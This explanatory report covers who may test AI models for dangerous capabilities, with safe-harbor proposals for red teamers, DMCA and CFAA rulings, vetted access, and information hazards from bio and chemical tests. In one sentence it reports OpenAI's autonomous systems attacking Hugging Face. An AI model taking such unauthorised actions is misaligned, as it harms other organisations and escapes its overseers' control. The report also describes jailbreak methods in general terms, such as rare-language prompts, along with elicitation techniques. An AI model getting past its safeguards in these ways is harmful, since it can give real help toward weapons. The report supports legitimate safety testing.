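# Who should be allowed to test AI models for dangerous capabilities: open researcher access and its limits

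## What is the disagreement about?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their AI models for potential harms, and a growing number of people outside the companies want to test them too. Much of this testing deals with everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving some patients worse advice than others. Dangerous-capability evaluations are more contentious. They test whether a model can give real help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. The two groups that argue most about these evaluations agree that outsiders should have a role, but disagree about which outsiders, how much of a model they should see, and what they may make public.

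### A bias test and a pathogen test

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is a good example of everyday testing. Young and Matthews gave 17 language models written descriptions of patients in pain and asked how bad the pain was and whether to offer an opioid. Within each case, they changed only the patient's race and sex, sometimes stating them outright and sometimes only hinting at them with a name. They detected no disadvantage for minority or female patients, although the smaller of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Earlier audits outside medicine, which they review, did find that models disadvantage names associated with racial minorities and women. They funded the work themselves and published the cases, names, code and all 58,080 raw responses online.

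Young and Matthews looked at individual names and found that Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain below every other group's because of a single name, Greg Baker, whose pain the model scored lower than anyone else's. The raw data is worth having because a sceptic can use the published files to rerun that check. Nobody gains the ability to do something terrible by reading 58,080 answers about pain relief.

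The version of a model on public sale is poorly suited to testing whether the model can help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. If it refuses, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to help or has only been trained not to. The tester therefore wants a helpful-only model, a version that will try to answer because it lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes outside evaluators who test models with refusal training, without it, or both. Some of the work is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a virologist might try to coax a model into planning an outbreak. Anthropic's biological tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, included expert red teaming and a trial in which people used the model to write virology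 protocols.

The pathogen tester has a problem that Young and Matthews did not have. If the model succeeds, the transcript that proves it may also be a set of usable instructions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that detailed test transcripts can reveal information about specific pathogens or about holes in a model's safeguards. Such a transcript is an information hazard, a risk that true information will spread and help someone cause harm. The conclusion of a test is usually safer to publish than the evidence. For example, Anthropic states publicly that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. Publishing the exchanges that would let readers check this judgement would be riskier. Even a conclusion can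 do some damage if it is specific enough. A headline announcing that a named model is surprisingly good at a particular step in making a particular agent would contain no recipe, but it would show bad actors where to look. Biosecurity researchers call this an attention hazard.

Evaluators often report their findings as uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. They usually measure it by giving one group a model and the internet, giving another group only the internet, and comparing the results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate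 as those without. However, they worked on a computer, and answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made the comparison in a laboratory, where novices attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Publishing a figure like 4.16 does not teach anyone virology, so tests for dangerous capabilities do not have to be entirely secret. Zhang and colleagues also report evidence that the danger is not limited to special versions of a model. Their participants used ordinary commercial models with safeguards in place, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses.

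### Two camps with a shared complaint

The harms-focused camp includes people who study algorithmic accountability (how automated decisions treat those subject to them), civil-rights advocates and security researchers. They take as their example discrimination audits and searches for software bugs, which outsiders carry out without asking the company's permission. Young and Matthews fit this pattern as independent researchers, people who test models without being employed, hired or selected by a developer. The safety-focused camp includes biosecurity organizations such as NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, and groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as METR and Apollo Research. Several of these groups work as external evaluators, outside organizations that test a model under an arrangement with its developer or a government, as METR did when it tested Mythos 5.1 for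 Anthropic.

Both camps distrust companies that evaluate their own models, and they use the same phrase to say so. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief in favour of wide access, presents outside research as the way to ensure that companies "do not grade their own homework". Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make the same complaint in their title, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges in its card for Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

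The camps are loose in both membership and interests. Stanford HAI, on the openness side, objects, among other things, that companies' terms forbid researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (trick them past their safeguards) to assess threats to national security. It is therefore asking for researchers to be allowed to test for dangerous capabilities. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center, a civil-rights institute, calls for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as on public releases, a worry that many safety researchers would recognize.

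The two camps disagree about how much harm a mistake would do. The harms-focused camp is thinking of problems like bias, which can turn up in any language, occupation or medical specialty. A handful of approved testers will miss most of it, and publishing a finding does little harm to anyone except the company. The other camp is thinking of pathogens, and fears that one careless or malicious tester could be enough to cause a disaster. Some risks concern both camps. A jailbreak that a researcher discovers while looking for racist output may work just as well for someone who wants a toxin, and the harms-focused camp also lists malware among its concerns. Still, the difference in focus explains why people who agree on the need for scrutiny can disagree about whether the same proposal is censorship or recklessness.

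The argument is only a few years old. In July 2023 several AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. After uneven results, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection. The safety side built its own institutions. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the auditing institute AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. In September 2026, amid public alarm after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic offered outside evaluators access like an employee's. Two months later OpenAI named four organizations whose staff would become "embedded assessors".

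### How many may test, how deeply, and what they may publish

A call to "open up the models" could mean letting thousands of people test a public chatbot (breadth), letting a few people inspect the internals of an unreleased model (depth), or requiring a company to publish what those few people find (publication). People arguing about access often switch between these meanings. Keeping them separate helps because the two camps take different positions on each.

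Openness advocates care most about having a wide range of people test models. Stanford HAI points to thousands of specialized experts around the world who could help to stress-test models but risk bans or legal action under companies' terms of service. It favours the safe harbor proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), under which companies promise not to sue researchers (the legal part) or suspend their accounts (the technical part) if they test in good faith and follow stated rules. For example, a researcher who followed the rules while jailbreaking a chatbot to see whether it would write malware would not be sued or lose their account. Researchers would still have only the access that any customer has, but with less fear of being punished for using it to test the model.

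Some on the other side support this idea too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of AVERI, endorses both the legal and the technical protection for researchers who meet specified conditions, though not blanket immunity. It adds that companies could offer these protections by contract without waiting for a law. The two camps therefore seem to agree broadly on the safe harbor itself, and the harder question is whether it should cover someone the company doesn't know who wants to test how much information about smallpox a model can provide.

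For that kind of work, the safety-focused camp usually prefers vetted access, which is given only after a check of who the tester is, why they want it and how they will protect what they learn. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on how risky a tool is, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify them. It covers specialized biology software, but AI companies already do something similar with general models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations must apply and pass verification to use Mythos. Mythos access is meant for people who want to use the model in their work rather than test it, but the vetting is much the same.

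This vetting cannot apply to an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and change its parameters. Young and Matthews ran several such models on their own machines, so no company could have suspended their access. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted an open letter that praises open-weight models for letting a broad community examine them and find their weaknesses. People who want to remove the models' safeguards have the same freedom.

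The depth of access is a separate issue, and safety-focused groups often ask for deeper access than others do. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, a tester sees only a model's outputs. With grey-box access, the tester also sees some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have written. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and modify everything. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access leads to fewer false negatives, cases in which a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Young and Matthews needed only black-box access for their question, but they needed it to a large number of models.

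Deeper access on the scale from black-box to white-box is not always more dangerous, however. Charnock and colleagues list the helpful-only model under black-box access, since the tester still sees only outputs, but they warn that a malicious evaluator could use it for help with a cyberattack. A tester who studies the internal workings of a model that still refuses harmful requests may be able to steal trade secrets, which is bad for the company but rather different from getting help with a weapon. Anyone who proposes "deeper access" ought to specify which kind they mean. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, does this with a matrix of access types and the risks they carry.

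Deeper access can mean access to the company as well as the model. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, set out its terms in a letter signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asked that evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and spaces as a company's own assessors, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). OpenAI's offer in November was narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Critics like Von Arx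 wanted OpenAI to let a small number of people see far more, not to let in the general public. European Union law also leans towards deeper access. It attaches extra duties to the most capable general models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and the accompanying code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access.

The camps are closer on publication than their reputations suggest. The demands in the Forum's letter are freedom to publish results and protection from retaliation, and a harms-focused researcher could endorse both as written. The safety-focused groups want to hold back particular contents, such as a working protocol, and they may accept a delay. Security researchers already work with delays under coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a phrase that switches off a model's refusals reports it privately to the developer and publishes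 after an agreed period that allows time for a fix. Biologists have a harder version of the problem, because no developer can fix the danger before publication. They use the term "dual-use research of concern" for legitimate life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The standard example is a set of experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets.

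Withholding results also has a drawback for the safety-focused camp. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts who could design a new biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined that judgement from outside the company, but could draw only on what Anthropic had made public.

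## Why do some researchers want access without a company's approval?

An outsider can ask a company for permission to test its model, or can open an ordinary account and start. Many researchers want to be free to test without approval, because a bad result would embarrass the company that decides whether to grant permission. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and 22 co-authors made this case in March 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which discussed now-outdated models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Researchers have also looked to copyright law and the companies' own contracts for protection when they test without approval, with mixed results.

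### Suspended accounts and chosen critics

Everyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts terms of service that include a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model. These policies forbid hate speech, malware and other harmful output, which red teamers deliberately try to produce. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into writing hate speech to find out how easy it is therefore breaks the same rule as a customer who wanted the hate speech. According to Longpre and colleagues, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others prohibited much of this research and allowed the company to sue or to close an account without giving a reason.

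Some companies used that power. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and said that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended people most often. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't check these accounts for themselves. They describe only one case, that of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who reported with Gary Marcus that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, so starting again cost money each time. In its terms, Midjourney also warned customers that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

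The lawsuits that researchers feared were mostly hypothetical. The closest example that Longpre and colleagues offer is OpenAI's defence against a suit by the New York Times, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. They had better examples from older fields, where companies had threatened or sued academics who studied computer security, and social media platforms had used their terms of service to keep researchers away from publicly visible data. Chatbots are harder to study than social media in one respect, because their outputs are private. A researcher can read public posts without the platform's help but needs an account to see what a closed model will write.

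There is little evidence of how much research all this prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, who described testers waiting for someone else to go first, sharing findings only with close contacts, or choosing milder problems to work on. They admit that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people who were too worried to start. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. Companies seem to have had the power to stop unwelcome research and to have used it occasionally.

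Several companies ran programs through which researchers could apply for access, and some gave successful applicants free credits or a deeper look at a model. Longpre and colleagues complain that applicants often heard nothing back, and report a "strong impression" that it helped to know someone at OpenAI, though that doesn't prove favoritism. The objection to these programs holds even if no one behaves badly, because a company that picks its testers has an obvious reason to prefer friendly ones, and applicants who hope to get in next year have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

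Longpre and colleagues' comparison of seven companies shows that rejected or suspended researchers could count on little in early 2024. "Partly" means that a company met only part of the criterion.

| Company | Access program for researchers | Safe harbor | Discloses how it enforces its policy | Gives reasons for penalties | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
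| Google | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

No company offered a full safe harbor. The partial safe harbors mostly protected traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, and left out research on jailbreaks and harmful output. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little protection to researchers whose findings displeased them. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, but the wording left some doubt about which activities it covered.

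Meta's Llama 2 offered a partial way around the problem because researchers could download it and test it on their own machines. This helped make it one of the two most studied model families, along with OpenAI's. But researchers would rather test the systems that millions of people use, and Llama 2's license ended if someone used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

### What the company promises and what the researcher owes

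The proposed remedy has two parts, because a company can punish a researcher in court or by closing an account.

The legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue, is mainly a response to two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. In return for the promise, the researcher follows a vulnerability disclosure policy, a set of rules including when to report a flaw, how long to wait before publishing and how to protect other people's privacy, with further conditions for the most dangerous exploits.

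Suppose a researcher discovers that a chatbot will answer almost anything if asked in a rarely spoken language. If the researcher reports it, waits for the agreed time and then publishes, the company cannot sue over the forbidden answers the test produced. The protection would not apply if the researcher had posted the trick online the same afternoon or used it to read other customers' conversations.

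Longpre and colleagues take their definition of good faith from the US Department of Justice, which announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Such research aims only to test for, investigate or fix a flaw, avoids harming anyone, and yields information that the researcher uses mainly to improve safety. Their proposal extends the definition from security flaws to anything a company's usage policy forbids a model to produce. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether research meets the definition. If the two sides disagree, the researcher has to be able to justify the work afterwards, in court if necessary.

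A promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher whose account has been closed, so a technical safe harbor would also protect researchers' access to the model. This is harder to arrange, because a company watching for misuse has to decide quickly whether to cut someone off, while a judge can spend months on whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. In one, universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers in advance and give them traceable keys to the model, and each organization is responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. In the other, the company keeps control of accounts but publishes its criteria, answers applications by a deadline, gives reasons for its decisions and hears appeals, ideally with an independent reviewer.

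The first of these is a form of vetting. For the technical safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues mostly want a gatekeeper other than the company, though they are often read as opposing gatekeepers altogether. Only the legal safe harbor is open to anyone who follows the rules. Their proposal is therefore closer than the slogans suggest to the managed access that biosecurity groups favor.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on conduct, so someone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules never had it. They add that strict terms deter honest people more than malicious ones, who go on exploiting flaws that nobody else dares to look for. I find this convincing about lawsuits, because hardly anyone planning a serious attack will be deterred by a possible claim for breach of contract. The argument is weaker when applied to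 account suspensions. Suspending someone halfway through a series of questions about a toxin may stop them from getting the last answer, but a ruling of bad faith six months later would come too late to do so. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbor, and their best answer is prior approval by a third party.

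The proposal covers hazardous outputs in less detail and deals mainly with whether they are legal. In some countries it is a crime to knowingly generate certain material, whatever the purpose, and images and video are the most likely to be illegal. A company cannot waive criminal law, so the proposal calls for government guidance and, where appropriate, protection in statute. But instructions can be dangerous without being illegal, and the proposal leaves that problem largely to the disclosure rules.

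The open letter of March 2024 showed that the idea was popular, and in June three of the co-authors took the case to policymakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to reward and protect people who find security flaws, but did not yet do the same for people who research AI safety. It said that risks to national security, among others, might go undiscovered.

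### A request to the Copyright Office

Researchers had meanwhile tried to remove one of the legal threats. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from section 1201 of the DMCA, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Security researchers won an exemption in 2015, but it was unclear whether it covered testing AI systems for problems other than security, such as discrimination or inaccuracy. In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI.

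The Office held a hearing in April 2024, and the transcript lists nine panelists (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). They included Longpre; Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which connects organizations with hackers who look for flaws in their systems; and Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council. Others represented film and music interests with a stake in digital locks, including the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs and a coalition of copyright owners called the Joint Creators. Nobody on the panel came from a large AI developer, although those companies' terms had caused the complaint.

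HackerOne wanted the Copyright Office to broaden the existing security exemption, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the same. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, supported an AI exemption modeled on the security one, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

The Office said no in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed it, reasoned that the harms the researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. The Office also called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies", as Ritti (2024) reported in *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*. Its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the Office and NTIA disagreed because NTIA tends to look at policy,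 while the Office looks at what the statute allows it to do.

The researchers did not get the exemption, but the Copyright Office concluded that writing jailbreak prompts, hiding instructions in a model's input, or opening a new account after a ban does not in itself violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that this falls short of a safe harbor. A researcher who breaks encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably still violates the DMCA, and the Office's view of copyright law offers no protection from the CFAA.

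Perlmutter's explanation is also close to what Longpre and colleagues had argued. Researchers suffer because companies control the accounts, and an exemption from section 1201 would not have restored any lost accounts. The decision is a good argument for the technical safe harbor, which no copyright official can grant.

The next three-year cycle has begun, and nothing yet shows that anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives August 24, 2026 as the deadline for petitions and says that the Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, counts 25 such petitions and names some of the classes, including captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. AI research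 is not among those named. The first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and any new exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030. If AI researchers missed the August deadline, they will have to wait about three years for another chance.

The Office does intend to renew the existing exemptions for good-faith security research and for academics at nonprofit institutions who break digital locks to analyze large collections of texts and films. Gayed reports that the Office thinks such analysis includes compiling training data for AI models. American law therefore more clearly exempts an academic who breaks a lock to help build a model than one who breaks a lock to check whether a model is biased.

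### HackerOne's contract and the developers' own rules

The Copyright Office was unwilling to act, so HackerOne turned to contracts. In January 2026 it published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. The company had also asked the Justice Department to extend its 2022 policy on prosecutions. HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science office that the policy does not explicitly cover AI red teaming for toxic content and other harms outside security, so people who do it "remain exposed to legal risk".

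An organization that adopts HackerOne's safe harbor agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, which removes the usual basis for a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to HackerOne (2026), the organization also agrees not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorized work. The promise covers only AI systems the organization owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a chatbot built on another company's model, a researcher can't assume that the model's developer has made the same promise. The announcement does not mention suspended accounts, so the safe harbor mainly provides the legal half of the protection Longpre and colleagues wanted.

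In a guide for its customers, HackerOne says that the AI version covers tests of a model's behavior, unintended outputs, robustness and "safety bypasses", which would include jailbreaks. It is stricter than Meta and Anthropic were in 2024 about who judges good faith. The organization should not decide alone. The two sides should try to agree, and if they cannot, they should look to established best practice. The organization also cannot withdraw the protection afterwards because it dislikes what the researcher found. But these passages are worded for security research, where people have had a long time to work out good practice. Longpre and colleagues found that people who test AI models did not even agree on whether to publish their prompts.

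HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default for every new program, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. If they do, their program still determines which systems researchers can test. HackerOne has not named any organization that has adopted the AI version. Its announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors, the US Department of Defense and others as HackerOne customers, not as adopters.

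The large developers have mostly kept to their own arrangements. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reviewed the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic when the framework came out. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network from applicants, commissions the work and decides who does what, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. This report counts these members as external evaluators. Researchers can apply separately to a program on safety and misuse, but it doesn't help independent researchers who would rather not apply.

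Outsiders can follow Anthropic's disclosure policy without joining a program. The policy defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability that the researcher can report, and it tells researchers to do no more than they need to prove the flaw exists. They must not reveal the flaw to anyone else without notice from Anthropic. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. These terms are reasonable for someone who finds a security flaw in Anthropic's servers, but they fit a discrimination audit badly, because an auditor may need thousands of answers to detect a pattern and may not regard the result as a vulnerability.

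Outside the United States the position is a little different, since European Union law includes a ban on retaliation against some evaluators.

### Jailbreaking a model to ask about a pathogen

A microbiologist with no ties to any AI company might want to know whether a jailbreak can get a public chatbot to help with a dangerous virus. None of these texts directly mentions that case, either to protect it or to rule it out.

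The proposal by Longpre and colleagues comes closest to protecting tests for dangerous biological capabilities. It covers every kind of output that usage policies forbid, and among the dangers that justify independent testing it cites research on how AI could help people acquire weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The body of the proposal has no separate rules for biology, so a microbiologist would get the same legal promise as someone testing for racist jokes, subject to any special conditions the disclosure policy sets for the most dangerous exploits.

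The Copyright Office's reasoning also helps, though narrowly. If a jailbreak prompt does not break a digital lock, it makes no difference whether the prompt is about viruses or mortgages. The Justice Department's policy is harder to apply. A trick that switches off a model's safeguards looks like a security flaw, so a prosecutor might well accept that the microbiologist was doing security research. But if the model answers without any trick and the microbiologist is measuring how good the answers are, the work is purely a dangerous-capability evaluation and looks much less like a search for a security flaw.

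The same distinction causes problems under the companies' rules. Anthropic's instruction to do the minimum needed to prove a flaw is sensible for a biological jailbreak, since the microbiologist can stop and report as soon as the model begins to comply, without producing a working protocol. Stopping there shows that the safeguard failed but reveals very little about uplift, because the first paragraph of an answer could lead to real help or to confident nonsense, and the microbiologist would have to read on to find out which. HackerOne's reference to safety bypasses has a similar limit, and a company that adopts the framework can still leave biological testing out of its program.

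A researcher who wants certainty about this kind of work therefore has to ask the company first, which the safe harbor was meant to make unnecessary. Openness advocates might get further by treating demonstrating a jailbreak and getting a complete answer as separate tasks. A rule that protects anyone who demonstrates a jailbreak and stops as soon as the model starts to comply would cover a good deal of useful testing at fairly low risk. It would be much harder to write a rule that lets a stranger continue until the answer is complete.

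## What harm can testing for dangerous capabilities do?

People who want to restrict dangerous-capability evaluations worry that testing a model's ability to help with weapons can create some of the danger the test is meant to detect.

### Why biosecurity groups want few testers

Most of the organizations that argue for restriction also run or study these tests, so they are not against testing itself. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, often before their release, reserves the right to change or refuse a test if "protections against potential harmful use of our testing are inadequate". The Meselson Center at RAND, an American research institute, reviews every one of its biosecurity projects for information hazards and can stop the most extreme ones under its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary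 Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reporting on biological tests "may unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand".

The Forum is an industry body whose members have a commercial reason to favor secrecy. SecureBio has less of a commercial reason, and it does not let developers redact its reports to hide poor performance.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a paper by academic biosecurity researchers, makes the related argument that evaluators should concentrate on abilities that could lead to a pandemic and test for them before a model's release. A tester's mistake would also do the most harm in those tests. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the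 most powerful models "for high-end national security risks".

One reason to prefer a small number of testers is that each additional tester raises the chance of a leak or misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each tester has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking or misusing something dangerous. With 20 testers, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%. With 2,000 testers, it is about 86%. The honesty of the average tester hardly matters, because one exception is enough and nobody can recall a working protocol once it has spread. However, the calculation assumes that every tester holds equally dangerous material, so it is no reason to stop 2,000 people from checking a public chatbot for racial bias.

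### How a test could help an attacker

A successful test produces a transcript, which someone has to keep so that others can check the score. The evaluator, the experts who mark the answers and the company may all hold copies. A stolen laptop or a badly configured shared folder could cause a leak even if the tester is honest. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could cut sensitive passages that are not central to the result and limit who sees the riskiest reports.

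SecureBio decides what to withhold partly by consulting a set of questions that models should refuse. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts 542 prompts into three groups: 249 that models should refuse for everyone, 149 that they should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless ones that they should always answer. Even without the answers, a list of the 249 questions that specialists consider most dangerous would help someone planning an attack.

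An answer key could do more harm than a transcript, because experts have checked the key, while a model's answer may be wrong in ways a beginner often can't detect. SecureBio's tests range from general biology to "practical troubleshooting of weaponizable agents". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes questions and detailed marking guides that the company wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. A guide like that shows its reader which details matter. SecureBio doesn't share the solutions to its private tests even with the companies whose models it examines. It also has a scientific reason to withhold them, since a test becomes useless if a company trains its model on the answers.

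Publicity can help an attacker choose a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Beam and others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The plans made with Beam scored lower, and the developer included the comparison to show that releasing Beam would add little risk. But the comparison could also lead an attacker to try Kimi K3 first, even though the difference was not statistically significant. This attention hazard came from a developer's own report, so keeping outsiders away from the model would not have prevented it.

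A model may fail a test only because the tester asked badly, so careful evaluators also develop ways to draw out its abilities, such as writing better prompts, giving it tools or training it further. Readers need to know about this work before they can trust a finding that a model can't do something, but an attacker can reuse the same methods on other questions and perhaps on other models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes testing for dangerous abilities from finding ways to elicit more of them, and warns that the latter "could be sensitive to share". Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted evaluators to publish these methods, while others feared that doing so would help people misuse models.

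The methods are becoming more valuable as models gain the ability to act. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can increasingly do some biological design work themselves. Earlier models could only explain how to use specialized design tools.

Finally, giving evaluators a helpful-only model creates a risk that someone will use it to do harm. SecureBio asks developers for such models. In OpenAI's tests, the helpful-only versions of gpt-oss seemed able to pull together information on all five stages of creating a biological threat. Someone who steals an evaluator's password can ask new questions and get help when something goes wrong, which a leaked transcript doesn't allow. However, the company can cancel the password, while aleaked transcript stays available. The extra danger also depends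 on what else is available. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, so an attacker has little need to steal a helpful-only version of them, but would gain more from stealing a helpful-only version of a much stronger closed model.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known case of a test that produced something hazardous comes from chemistry. In 2020 Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference series on chemical and biological weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina drug discovery company, to talk about how someone might misuse AI in its field. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, published in 2022 by the company's Fabio Urbina, its chief executive, Ekins, and two co-authors, describes the test. They had worked on neurotoxins and Ebola, but they wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us".

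The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally rewards molecules that seem likely to act on a chosen target in the body and penalizes those that seem likely to be toxic. For the conference, Urbina and his colleagues made it reward toxicity as well. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, along with new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than known weapons.

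According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical boundary just by running the program, and decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the substances. The experiment showed that it is easy to repurpose a drug-discovery program to design possible chemical weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that it did not show that the new molecules are toxic, because nobody made them.

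The published article left out details of the method, although its reviewers could see them. Ekins recalls that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers cut more details after the authors had censored themselves. The process took five months, and the journal then accidentally published the article before telling the authors.

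*The Economist*, the *Financial Times* and the BBC covered the article. The team briefed the White House science office, and Ekins lists a call from the FBI and an invitation to a workshop in The Hague on AI in chemistry. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told *Scientific American* that the team was right to stop, because once they had demonstrated the threat, "their obligation was not to push it any further". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, said that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice, and that regulating the software on this evidence could be premature.

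Sam Weiss Evans argued in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology) that American rules focus on lists of known pathogens and so miss new threats like this one. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* examines ways to keep people from designing such molecules, but concedes that a state might be able to recreate any data researchers withheld.

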